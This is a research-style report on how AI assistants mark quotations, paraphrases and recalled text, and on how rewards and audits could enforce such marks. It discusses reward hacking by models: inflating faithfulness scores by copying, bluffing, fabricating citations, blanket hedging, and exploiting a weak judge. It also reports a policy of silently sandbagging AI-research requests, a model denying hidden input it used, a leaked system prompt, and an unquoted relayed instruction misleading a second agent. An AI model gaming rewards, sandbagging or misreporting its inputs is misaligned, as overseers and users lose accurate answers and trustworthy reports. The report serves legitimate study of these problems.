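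These defaults apply only when the assistant reports a source. A user who asks for a short story wants invented dialogue, so the assistant doesn't need to label each line. Quotation marks around a song title don't need a label either, because they don't mislead anyone.

### One answer, unmarked and marked

Suppose a different tenant, who has lived in her flat for eighteen months, uploads her lease and an email from her German landlord. She asks whether she can move out and what she has to do. An assistant without web access answers:

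> Yes, after eighteen months you can leave. The tenant may end the lease on two months' notice, but not during the first year. You have to return the flat clean and hand over all the keys on the last day. Your landlord says that an email is enough. Tenants should keep proof of the date they gave notice.

All of this may be correct, but the tenant can't tell that the second sentence is copied word for word from the lease and the third is a paraphrase. The landlord's remark is a translation, and she can't see what he wrote. The last sentence sounds like another term of the lease, but it comes from a government guide that the assistant only partly remembers.

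The marked version is only a little longer:

> Yes, you can leave after eighteen months. Clause 9 reads, "The tenant may end the lease on two months' notice, but not during the first year." Under clause 14, you have to return the flat clean and hand over all the keys on the last day. Your landlord wrote, "Eine E-Mail genügt" ("An email is enough"). From memory, the government's renting guide tells tenants to keep proof of the date they gave notice.

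The marks add fourteen words. Seven are in the last sentence, where the assistant has to name a source the tenant didn't supply. The paraphrase of clause 14 needs only the clause number. The translation needs no label, because the tenant uploaded the German email and knows who translated it. If the text is for someone else, the assistant should add "machine translation" inside the brackets.

### What developers' published rules require

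The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, developers' instructions, users' requests and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. Under the spec, tone and style are guidelines, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

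This distinction applies to fidelity marks. Whether quoted words come from the source is a matter of truthfulness, while the phrasing of a label is a matter of style. If a user writes in slang, the assistant can say "going off memory here" instead of "from memory, wording may differ", but it still shouldn't give a false quotation. A novelist who asks for a mock interview has explicitly requested invented quotations and knows they are invented. The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI intends, usually for the present or up to three months ahead.

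Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, the instructions it places before every conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page with the prompt in English, gives the version of 1 September 2026. The prompt instructs Claude to say when it can't verify a web address, figure, name or fact that it states, and to say it doesn't know if it has no real basis for one. This is close to the default for recalled text, although it concerns facts rather than wording. Anthropic also wants caveats to be brief.

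The most specific rule concerns medicine. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page containing another English prompt, covers people who ask about over-the-counter medicine for a child. Claude must find the product's label online and check it against an official copy. If it can't, it must not give a number from memory, and it refers the parent to the dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The reasoning is that a small error can seriously harm an infant. A parent with a crying child might well act on the number and overlook the words "from memory", so it is better to leave the number out. The rule does not apply to health professionals who ask for their work.

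In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "scare quotes around invented labels", which makes its other quotation marks a more reliable sign of quotation. Anthropic also tells Claude not to quote or paraphrase the user's own messages unless asked, because this can seem rude. A lease pasted into the chat is part of the user's message, so this instruction covers it. A question about the lease presumably counts as asking, but Claude has to infer that.

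The published rules are incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a rule that he couldn't find in its published prompt. According to its reply, further blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. They include "web search and citation guidelines", which would be the most relevant instructions for quoting web pages. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but leaked prompts also suggest that much remains unpublished.

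*Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the published Fable 5.2 prompt with one that a hacker extracted. The published text has 31,881 characters and the leaked one 953,659. Most of the difference is tool definitions and instruction manuals, but about 196,000 of the leaked characters deal with behaviour, memory and safety, which is roughly six times as long as the whole published prompt. The article traces the leak to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two texts may partly describe different products.

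A leaked rule could interfere with marking quotations as recalled from memory. 凤凰网 reports that Claude isn't allowed to say "according to my memory" when it uses stored details about a user, so that people don't feel watched. The rule covers personal information, not poems or statutes, but a model that applied it too broadly would also drop those words when quoting a text from memory, where readers need them.

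### Limits on quotation

The Fable 5.1 prompt also bars Claude from giving users lyrics, poetry, or extracts from a book or article, "in whole or in part". Once Claude has declined, it keeps declining narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation, and offers to describe or analyse the work. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt if Claude is sure of the date. Willison found that this section was new in Fable 5.1. He doubts it was a coincidence that it appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on lyrics.

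Read literally, the ban restricts much more than copyright law does. Its exemption for old works covers only lyrics and poems, so Claude could recite a Shakespeare sonnet but could not quote ten words from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes. The ban would also cover Sharon Graham's remark about pay cuts if Claude had found it in a BBC article, even though readers have good reason to want a speaker's exact words. Anthropic almost certainly did not intend either result, and Claude may not apply the rule so strictly.

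The restriction also varies between models, and the refusal rules in the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November don't contain it. Anthropic automatically passes some questions for its Fable models to Opus 5 as a safety measure, so two questions in one conversation could fall under different published rules on quotation. The 凤凰网 article on Fable 5.2 is mainly about tools and security and doesn't cover whether the restriction remains in the newer prompt.

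When quotation is limited, the assistant has to put more of each answer into its own words, which a string match can't check, even though readers still need the exact words. The easiest way to avoid quoting a passage is to change a word or two and leave out the quotation marks, so that Graham's "our members can't afford to have savage pay cuts" becomes "members cannot afford savage pay cuts". Readers would take this for the assistant's summary of her position when it is almost entirely her language. An assistant that isn't allowed to quote should restate the idea in its own words and attribute it, as in "Graham said that cuts on this scale would leave Unite's members unable to manage."

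A limit is legitimate because publishers and songwriters lose income if people can get a work from an assistant for free, and an assistant that recites pages of a novel exposes its developer to lawsuits. But one attributed sentence rarely replaces the book. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Anthropic's copyright methods "overkill" and guessed that constantly stressing the subject does more harm than the company realises. He was writing about Fable 5, before the stricter wording appeared.

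### Should the assistant mention the rule?

When an assistant paraphrases, a reader may assume that the exact wording was unimportant or that the assistant didn't have it. If the assistant paraphrased because a rule required it, both assumptions are wrong, and a reader who needs the exact words may stop looking for them.

OpenAI's published principles support telling the user. If a model can't carry out an instruction, OpenAI wants it to say so explicitly and then do the rest. The company also promises to be transparent with ChatGPT users about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, especially if it adapts that behaviour significantly.

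When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated in the documentation that the model would identify requests about developing the most advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company made the limit visible and apologised, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, citing a Wired article. A silent limit on quotation is much milder, because a paraphrase can still be accurate. But in both cases the user can't tell whether the model was unable to do better or was following a rule.

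Disclosure also has drawbacks. A company may have good reasons to keep an instruction confidential. A model may also give the wrong reason for a paraphrase, citing a rule when it paraphrased out of habit. And if the assistant explained every paraphrase, the explanations would soon be longer than the answers.

A short statement avoids most of this:

> I can't quote the article here, so this is a paraphrase. The exact wording is in its third paragraph.

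An assistant should say how faithfully it reproduced a source when the user asked for the exact words or obviously needs them, as a lawyer would. Someone who only wants to know what an article argues needs only the attribution.

### The case against marking

Marking the answer about the lease makes it about a quarter longer, and some people would object to the clutter, since a phone screen has little room. But most of the added words tell the tenant where to look, which she would want anyway. The others should meet a sensible test from the Fable 5.1 prompt, that every word of an answer should add something different. "From memory" does so when it separates one sentence from the rest, while a notice that AI can make mistakes adds nothing new after the first answer.

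If developers label every passage to be safe, readers learn to ignore the labels. Suppose an assistant recalls 10 of every 100 passages from memory. If it labels all 100, the reader learns nothing from the label, because the chance that a labelled passage came from memory is still 10 per cent. If it labels only 12, including all 10 recalled passages, the chance rises to 83 per cent.

A harder objection is that an unreliable mark may be worse than none, because readers who trust it stop checking. Suppose 10 of 100 quotations are wrong. If readers catch a share *k* of the errors without marks, they miss 10(1 − *k*). If the assistant flags a share *d* of the errors and readers trust every quotation it doesn't flag, they miss 10(1 − *d*). The marks therefore help only if *d* is greater than *k*.

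Casual readers seldom check even citations, so their *k* is small. An assistant that flagged only a fifth of its false quotations would probably still help them. A lawyer who compares every quotation with the judgment has a *k* close to one, so she should keep checking however the assistant marks its quotations.

There is reason to distrust what a model says about its own sources. According to 凤凰网, after the Fable 5.2 leak, the hacker typed "I like turtles" into a hidden tag that accompanies each message. Claude twice insisted that the message was blank, but when asked to guess the hacker's favourite animal, it answered "turtle". This is a single anecdote about a hidden tag, but it shows a model denying that it had received text that evidently influenced its answer.

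Models can also make false statements because a company tells them to. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, follows system prompts that tell it to assert claims it knows are false more often than other recent Claude models do. A business using such a model could instruct it to describe every quotation as word for word.

An assistant should label a quotation "word for word" only if it has passed a string match, because a reader who trusts a mistaken label may skip a check they needed. It can use "from memory" freely, since a mistake there only leads the reader to make a needless check.

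The last objection comes from users who want clean text, such as a wedding speech, a slide or a letter. They are right that "from memory, wording may differ" has no place in a toast. But the assistant can put its notes above or below the text, where the user can read them and leave them out. It can also choose material that needs no label. If the tenant in the marked example asks for a letter to her landlord, the assistant could write:

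> Under clause 9 of my lease ("The tenant may end the lease on two months' notice, but not during the first year"), I am giving you two months' notice from today. As you wrote, "Eine E-Mail genügt".

The letter has no labels because it has to be clean text, but both quotations are exact. The assistant left out the translation because the landlord can read German, and the half-remembered advice because it doesn't belong in a letter. Even when an assistant can't add labels, it can still use quotation marks only for exact words.

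### Marks that disappear

The assistant can mark everything correctly and the reader may still receive none of it. Different marks fail in different places:

| Mark | Copied as plain text | Read aloud | Summarised by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | Stay | Disappear | Often disappear |
| Words within the sentence | Stay | Stay | May disappear |
| A label above the answer | Stays only if the reader copies it | Stays if the software reads it | May disappear |
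| Links, italics or colour | Often disappear | Disappear | Often disappear |

Links are especially easy to lose because they usually depend on the software that displays the answer. *Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt* (leaked-system-prompts, 2025), an unofficial copy of an older prompt, requires Claude to wrap every claim from a web search in a tag listing the numbers of the sentences that support it. An app can turn these tags into links. But the numbers mean nothing outside the conversation, so someone who pastes only the visible text into an email loses the connection to the source.

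Quotation marks survive copying but can't be heard, which matters when someone uses Claude's voice mode hands-free in a car. A spoken answer has to mark a quotation with words, such as "I'm quoting the lease" before it and "that's the end of the clause" after it.

OpenAI points out that a model working inside another company's software can't know what the end user sees, or even whether there is an end user. Relying on formatting alone to show how faithfully the assistant reproduced a source is therefore risky.

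An assistant can lose access to a source as well as a mark. In very long ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's software cuts older material to make room, and the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. Suppose the tenant uploaded her lease at the start and asks for clause 14 two hundred messages later. If the software has cut the lease, the assistant no longer has a provided source, and anything it puts in quotation marks is a reconstruction from whatever remains. It should check that it still has the text and ask her to upload the lease again if it doesn't.

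Dropping quotation marks can also create a security problem when one agent passes text to another. OpenAI gives quoted text no authority, so a model should treat an instruction inside a quotation as information about the source. Suppose one agent reads a web page that contains the sentence "Send this file to everyone in the company". If it passes the sentence to a second agent without quotation marks, the second agent may mistake it for a request from the user and send the file.

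A well-labelled summary can still mislead when someone quotes it without its context. Willison has GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from another company, summarise each change to Claude's prompts. Its summary for Fable 5.1 describes a ban on "lyrics, poems, and book passages in any amount", which leaves out articles and the exemption for lyrics and poems from before 1929. Willison names Luna as the author of the summary and quotes the full rule earlier in the same post, so his readers can find what is missing. Anyone who passed on Luna's line alone would remove that context and imply that Claude refuses to recite Shakespeare.

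The most durable approach is to choose wording that stays accurate if the label is lost. For example, a recalled line without quotation marks still reads as an attributed paraphrase if "From memory" is dropped. Attribution also lasts longer when it is part of the sentence. Someone who copies "Clause 9 allows two months' notice" also copies the source, which would be lost if the sentence were "Two months' notice (see above)".

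For long documents, a note at the top can identify which parts are summarised and which are verbatim. *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), an unofficial copy that a user shared, opens with a two-sentence note that the definitions of about twenty tools are summarised and that "everything else is the actual instruction text". If the note is accurate, readers know which parts they can quote. The page's general banner describes the content as unverified but doesn't distinguish between the parts. Anyone who copies a passage from the middle has to repeat the relevant half of the note, because people who read only that passage won't see it.

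Agents can do better than prose, because software can carry the kind of reproduction in a separate field. An agent that passes on clause 9 could send four pieces of information:

- the text, "The tenant may end the lease on two months' notice, but not during the first year."
- the kind, verbatim quotation
- the source, clause 9 of the uploaded lease
- the check, a string match against the file

If a second agent shortens the text to "two months' notice after the first year", it should change the kind to "paraphrase", delete the result of the check, and keep the original sentence alongside the new one. A third agent drafting the tenant's letter can then quote the lease itself, and the tenant can see that the lease does not specify when she may give notice.

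## Can models be trained to mark fidelity correctly?

A developer can write the defaults from the last section into an assistant's instructions or train the model to follow them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program or another model gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Reinforcement learning can only teach the kinds of fidelity that the scorer can detect, and some are much easier to detect than others.

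| Kind | What the reward has to check | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | The words occur in the source | A string match |
| Paraphrase | The meaning matches the passage | A judge |
| Summary | The claims are supported and nothing important is missing | A judge that knows what matters to the reader |
| Translation | The meaning is the same in both languages | A judge that knows both languages |
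| Reconstruction | The label fits how well the model knows the text | A string match, if the developer has the original |

Models are easiest to train on quotations from a provided source, because checking a quotation with a string match takes very little compute and always gives the same result. Examples alone can also help a lot, as they did for Breeze-7B in Chen and Ou's study of education plans.

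The judge in the next three rows is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a small model trained to judge whether the evidence supports an answer. It was right 84 per cent of the time on its own benchmark. When a judge wrongly passes an answer, training reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

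Reconstruction is difficult for a different reason. The developer can ask the model for a poem without providing the text, then compare the result with the original. But the model has to choose between quotation marks and "from memory" before that comparison, so it must estimate how likely it is to be right.

### Early training on quotations

GopherCite's restricted decoding guaranteed exact words but not useful ones. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used human judgments to train the model to choose good evidence:

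1. They showed DeepMind's Gopher model a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked paid raters which were good. This gave them about 5,000 training examples.
2. They fine-tuned the model on answers that the raters found plausible and supported. After only 60 training steps, it quoted perfectly about 75 per cent of the time even without restricted decoding.
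3. Raters compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict their preferences from 33,242 rated pairs.
4. The second model's predictions then served as the reward for reinforcement learning. They could also be used to pick the best of many answers to a question.

On short factual questions, raters found 50 per cent of the fine-tuned model's first answers plausible and supported. Reinforcement learning raised this to 61 per cent, but picking the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned model raised it to 80 per cent. On questions that needed an explanation, combining reinforcement learning with selection gave the best result, 67 per cent.

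The reward model received each quotation without the rest of the page. It could therefore learn that a passage seemed to support an answer, but not that the next sentence retracted it, so it would have missed Janet Malcolm's cut in Jeffrey Masson's remarks.

In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Zhang, Marone and colleagues trained models to reproduce text from memory. Their method, Quote-Tuning, samples several answers to a question and measures what share of each answer's 25-character strings occurs in Wikipedia. It then pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and trains the model to prefer the first. The average share rose from 34.9 to 54.5 per cent when Llama 2 7B Chat answered questions, and from 25.7 to 59.2 per cent when the base model continued Wikipedia articles.

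In this report's terms, Quote-Tuning teaches copying rather than quotation. In the published example, the trained model mixes Wikipedia's words with its own without quotation marks, and only the researchers' highlighting shows which are which. Someone with the right software can verify the copied parts, but an ordinary reader can't tell which parts were copied.

*ParaPO* trains models in the opposite direction, to stop them from reciting by accident. The researchers gave each model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages it continued most exactly. A larger model paraphrased these passages, and the model under training learned to prefer the paraphrases.

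The training also made the model worse at deliberate quotation. When asked for the opening of a public-domain book or a poem, Tulu 3 8B succeeded 28 per cent of the time before the training and only 5.5 per cent after it. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt, "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", reversed the preference whenever the line was "Yes", and mixed in ordinary training data. The resulting model succeeded at quotation 27.5 per cent of the time with "Yes", and its rate of reciting web text fell from 19.9 to 7.6 per cent with "No".

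A single model can therefore learn both behaviours and switch between them. But the developer chooses which behaviour is active, and the model's output doesn't indicate that choice to the reader. The standard for "success" was also loose, since an opening counted if a little over half of its words matched in the right order.

### Rewards for citations

Models don't reliably learn to cite well just from rewards for correct answers. In *Veri-R1* (2025), a small claim-checking model's choice of evidence improved for about 40 training steps and then worsened, unless the model had a separate reward for evidence. *MCite-RL* (2026) reports that citations improved slightly and then levelled off without their own reward, but kept improving with one.

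Rewarding a model for the number of citations it gives is the wrong approach. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for citations, legal jargon and length in its answers to yes-or-no legal questions. Citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61, but the share of answers that gave a yes or no fell from 90 to 11 per cent. Many answers may have hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion.

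Ordinary training may already contain a weak form of this incentive. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, some raw and some trained as assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained versions but not in the raw ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations scored the trained versions' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, because they cited more. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, is possible but not proven. The trained models may just have been following the instruction to cite. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which this study didn't do.

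Better rewards check each claim. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains research agents, a judge gives a claim 1 point if its cited passages fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The judge separately checks whether the passages are relevant. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one, so the model can't avoid the check by leaving citations out.

The judge's prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes full support as a case where "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical." A good paraphrase doesn't fit that description, so a model trained on the judge's verdicts could learn that copying is safer.

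*EvidenceRL* (2026) compares an answer's reasoning with each source separately and keeps the strongest result, whether support or contradiction. This prevents a large number of other documents from outweighing the relevant one. But if one source supports a claim with a score of 0.9 and another contradicts it with −0.8, the reward uses only the 0.9 and doesn't reflect the disagreement.

### Faithfulness rewards and copying

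The usual reward for a faithful summary or answer is the share of its sentences that the source supports. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that a model can raise this share without paraphrasing any better. Let *a* be the share of supported sentences among those in the model's own words, *k* the share among copied ones and *ρ* the proportion of sentences that are copied. The reward is

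R = a + ρ(k − a)

In one set of answers labelled by people, 12.2 per cent of sentences in the models' own words were unsupported, compared with 1.9 per cent of copied sentences. At those rates, raising the copied proportion from 40 to 70 per cent would add about three percentage points (0.3 × 0.103) to the reward, even though the model's own sentences would be no more reliable.

Models learned this shortcut in training. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the reward, its score rose from 87.1 to 98.9 per cent. The share of words copied in long runs rose from 39 to 73 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The model's answers also contained the correct short answer less often.

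The obvious remedies made the model refuse more often. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model held copying at its old level, but refusals rose from 6 to 15 per cent. A direct penalty for copying cut it to 12 per cent, but the model then declined to answer 64.5 per cent of the questions. Pham and colleagues note that earlier work on summaries found similar trade-offs, in which summaries became more faithful by copying more or by being less informative.

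Their own method scores sentences instead of whole answers. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words lie in runs of five or more words copied from the source.
- It says more than the question already did.
- The source supports it.

Training then compares the sentence with every other sentence the model wrote for that question. Across four models and five sets of questions, this typically led to 38 per cent fewer errors in the models' own sentences and 46 per cent more supported sentences. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for one model, whose share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 to 24.8 per cent.

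This reward gives a correctly marked quotation nothing, which is a serious flaw for an assistant that also has to quote. A tenant who asks what clause 9 says needs the copied sentence. Pham and colleagues suggest ordinary faithfulness rewards for applications that prefer quotation, but those produce copying with or without quotation marks. A better rule, which nobody seems to have tested, would give credit for copied words only if they are inside quotation marks and pass a string match.

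### What a false quotation should cost

Suppose a model is answering from memory. An exact quotation earns 1, a false one costs *c* and a paraphrase earns 0. If the chance that the quotation is exact is *q*, its expected reward is

q − c(1 − q)

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, the model should quote if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be exact, and with *c* = 9, more than 90 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for factual tests and wants the instructions to state the required confidence. (It pairs 75 per cent with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

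The effect depends on whether the model can estimate *q*. Suppose it receives 100 requests for lines of poetry, 50 for famous lines that it gets right 98 per cent of the time and 50 for obscure lines that it gets right 30 per cent of the time. The table shows what would earn the most reward.

| | c = 1 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can tell them apart | Quotes the 50 famous lines, 1 of them wrongly | The same |
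| Model that can't | Quotes all 100 lines, 36 of them wrongly | Quotes nothing |

The second model can estimate only its average chance of being correct, 64 per cent, so it learns to quote every poem or none. A high enough penalty for false quotations removes all 36 of them but also the 64 correct ones, because the penalty can't teach the model which poems it can reproduce accurately.

Even a model that can estimate its chances may not learn from the penalty. A popular training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains four false quotations and four paraphrases, each false quotation earns −1 with *c* = 1 and −9 with *c* = 9, while each paraphrase earns 0. After the division, the false quotations get −1 and the paraphrases +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no extra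 effect here.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, identified this as one reason an earlier attempt to train a model for different levels of confidence had failed. They removed the division and scaled the rewards down for very high targets, where the penalties would otherwise have dominated training. Their 4-billion-parameter model then adapted to the target in its prompt. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19 to 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 per cent, well short of the 90 per cent requested.

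These were factual, mathematical and scientific questions. It is still untested whether models can judge how exact their wording is, though the probabilities they compute as they write are a plausible starting point. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that a correct answer had a higher average token probability than an incorrect one in 73 to 86 per cent of random pairs. The researchers used this signal to train models to say "I'm not sure" when the probability was low.

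For wording, a developer wouldn't need such an indirect signal. *ParaPO* already sorted passages by how exactly a model could continue them. The same comparison could produce training examples that put quotation marks around passages the model recites exactly and label the others "from memory".

### How a model could game the reward

A reward for exact quotations encourages very short ones. If a model gets each word right independently with probability 0.97, a three-word quotation is exact 91 per cent of the time and a 25-word quotation only 47 per cent. With *c* = 9, quoting more than three words would lose reward on average. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in Quote-Tuning, whose score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones.

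A minimum length would help, but models could pad quotations to reach it. It seems better to reward a quotation only if it supports the whole claim or covers the whole passage the user asked for. The medical guideline test offers indirect evidence for this, because it changed the prompt rather than a reward. When the prompt asked for a passage that supported every point made, quotations were longer and more of them gave full support.

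A model could also quote an irrelevant passage exactly. A string match would accept any sentence from the lease as evidence about the notice period, but human raters catch this easily. When Menick and colleagues paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters accepted only 3.5 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent when people had chosen the evidence. *DR Tulu* uses a language model for this check, which is cheaper but less reliable.

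Dropping the quotation marks is harder to prevent. If software checks only text inside the marks, a model can copy a passage without them and take no risk. The incentive grows if an unchecked paraphrase earns some reward *b* instead of 0, because quoting then pays only when

q > (b + c) ÷ (1 + c)

With *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the required chance of exactness rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the same kind of choice in other tasks. In one, a model could call a computer program correct, which earned a reward of *b* without a check, or call it buggy and supply an input that made it fail, which earned *r* if the input worked. If such attempts succeed with probability *p*, the honest answer on a buggy program should earn more on average when *pr* is greater than *b*. In seven experimental conditions, no run with *pr* above *b* ended with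 the model bluffing. When *pr* was below *b*, models usually learned to bluff unless they got better at the checked task quickly enough.

Rewarding the checked answer too much also caused errors. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. By analogy, a developer who rewards quotations too much may train a model to quote where the reader wanted a paraphrase. The experiments used small models and didn't involve quotation, so the exact thresholds may not carry over.

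The most direct countermeasure is to search the unquoted text for copied words too. Pham and colleagues' test for copied runs does this. Every model they trained with it copied less than before, and the models didn't learn to stay just under the test's limit. But the test misses close rewording. "Members cannot afford savage pay cuts" shares only three consecutive words with Sharon Graham's original remark, so it would count as the assistant's own sentence. Catching it would require a looser comparison, which would also flag legitimate paraphrases that have to reuse names and technical terms.

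Finally, a model could label everything uncertain. If training never penalizes the label "from memory", a model that always uses it is never wrong. Sahoo and Shenk prove more generally that never committing to an answer is an optimal strategy if a reward measures only surface features and doesn't penalize abstaining.

The reward for the label "from memory" therefore has to be smaller than the reward for a correct quotation. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments included a small model that solved 70 per cent of school maths problems. By their rule, the reward for "I don't know" has to be less than 0.7 times the reward for a right answer, or the model will learn to stop attempting the problems. A developer could also penalise the model for using "from memory" on passages that it reproduces exactly in repeated tests.

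Pham and colleagues' method went too far in some models, almost eliminating refusals, including on questions that the source didn't answer, where a refusal would have been better. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a separate reward for declining when the documents lack the answer. A reward for marking text "from memory" could similarly apply only when the developer has withheld the source.

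### Training models to report their own shortcuts

Another approach trains the model to describe its answer honestly afterwards, without changing the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, when asked. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer.

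Rewarding confessions separately from answers removes one reason to hide a misquotation. If the same reward covered both, admitting that a quotation came from memory might lower the model's score for the answer. OpenAI tested the separation by grading answers with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

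In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which it broke an instruction. If it broke instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. That is a serious limitation for quotations, because a model can admit that it paraphrased a clause only if it knows it did. A model that has memorised Turing's version of Lovelace's sentence has no reason to think it is misquoting her. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

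A simpler method is to train on examples alone. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant gives a right or wrong answer and then truthfully says which it was. A developer could build a similar dataset for quotations by asking "Was that word for word?" after each one and using a string match to determine the correct reply.

### Training all five together

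No published study seems to have trained a model to use all five marks. *ParaPO* comes closest. It trains one model both to recite and to paraphrase, but these are only two of the five kinds, and it doesn't teach the model to mark either.

Training the marks separately could undo earlier progress, because rewarding one kind can damage another. *ParaPO*'s first version lost most of its ability to quote, and Pham and colleagues' reward would discourage quotation altogether. A combined experiment could ask the model to quote clause 9 of a lease, paraphrase it, translate it and summarise the page around it, with a different check scoring each answer. The developer would then remove the lease and ask for the clause again. An exact answer in quotation marks would earn the reward while the model had the lease, but after its removal the model would have to mark its answer "from memory" instead.

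The checks for quotation and reconstruction already exist. The summary would need a judge that penalises leaving out the rule about the first year. The usual metric, the share of summary sentences that the source supports, doesn't penalise omissions. The translation would need a judge that can tell a small change in meaning from a normal difference between languages, and human experts often disagree about that.

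## Can outsiders check whether the marks are true?

A developer that trains a model to mark its quotations can report that the training worked, but the public has to take that report on trust unless someone outside the company can also test the model. Outsiders see only the finished answers, so they have to work back from an answer to its source.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose that a tenants' association wants to know whether an assistant correctly marks what it passes on from leases and renting guides. It could proceed like this:

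1. Ask a fixed set of questions, several times each because the answers vary. Save every answer with its formatting and links, the date, the model's name and the settings.
2. Extract each passage that carries a mark, such as quotation marks, "from memory" or "machine translation", and record which kind of reproduction the mark promises. Leave out titles and other quotation marks that don't claim to quote anyone.
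3. Obtain the source as it stood when the assistant answered. If that is impossible, record the passage as "not checked" and never as "not found".
4. Apply the test that fits the mark.
5. Send the doubtful cases to people, along with a random sample of the cases that looked clear, because software can be wrong about those too.

The table shows how much of step 4 software can do.

| Kind | What software can decide | What needs judgement |
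|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | Whether the words occur in the source, in order | Whether a cut or missing context changed the meaning |
| Paraphrase | Whether the sentence names a source, and how many words it copies | Whether the meaning is the same |
| Summary | Whether its names and numbers occur in the source | Whether it leaves out something the reader needed |
| Translation | Whether the original words occur in the source | Whether the translation means the same |
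| Reconstruction | How close the wording is to the original, once someone has found it | Whether the assistant really lacked the text |

Even for quotations, a string match shows only that the wording is exact, not that the quotation supports the claim. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotations for 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of the claims.

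The strictness of the match should depend on its purpose. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a research paper's ideas are new. If the system quotes an earlier paper as evidence against a claim of novelty and software can't find the quotation there, the system automatically withdraws the objection. The search needs a confidence score of only 0.6, so it tolerates many differences. Ada Lovelace's sentence without the word "no" keeps nine of its ten words and would probably pass. This threshold is good enough for locating a passage but far too loose for certifying a quotation.

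Software can also flag doubtful cases. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a program scored how well each citation matched a database record. It labelled scores of at least 0.85 "existing", scores below 0.60 "fabricated" and everything between "unresolved". When the researchers checked 100 citations by hand, "existing" was right 97 per cent of the time and "fabricated" 88 per cent, but "unresolved" only 43 per cent. Manual checking is therefore most useful for the unresolved citations.

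If there are too many doubtful cases to check, reviewers can start with the most dangerous. Kartáč and colleagues had a model rate from 1 to 5 how much harm each veterinary claim could do if it were wrong, then raised the rating to the power of 2.426. An unsupported drug dose, rated 5, therefore counts about fifty times as much as a wrongly expanded abbreviation, rated 1.

### Passages that should have had a mark

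This procedure starts from the marks, so it can't find passages that should have been marked but weren't. If the auditor has the source, software can search the unmarked text for copied runs of words, though this misses close paraphrases.

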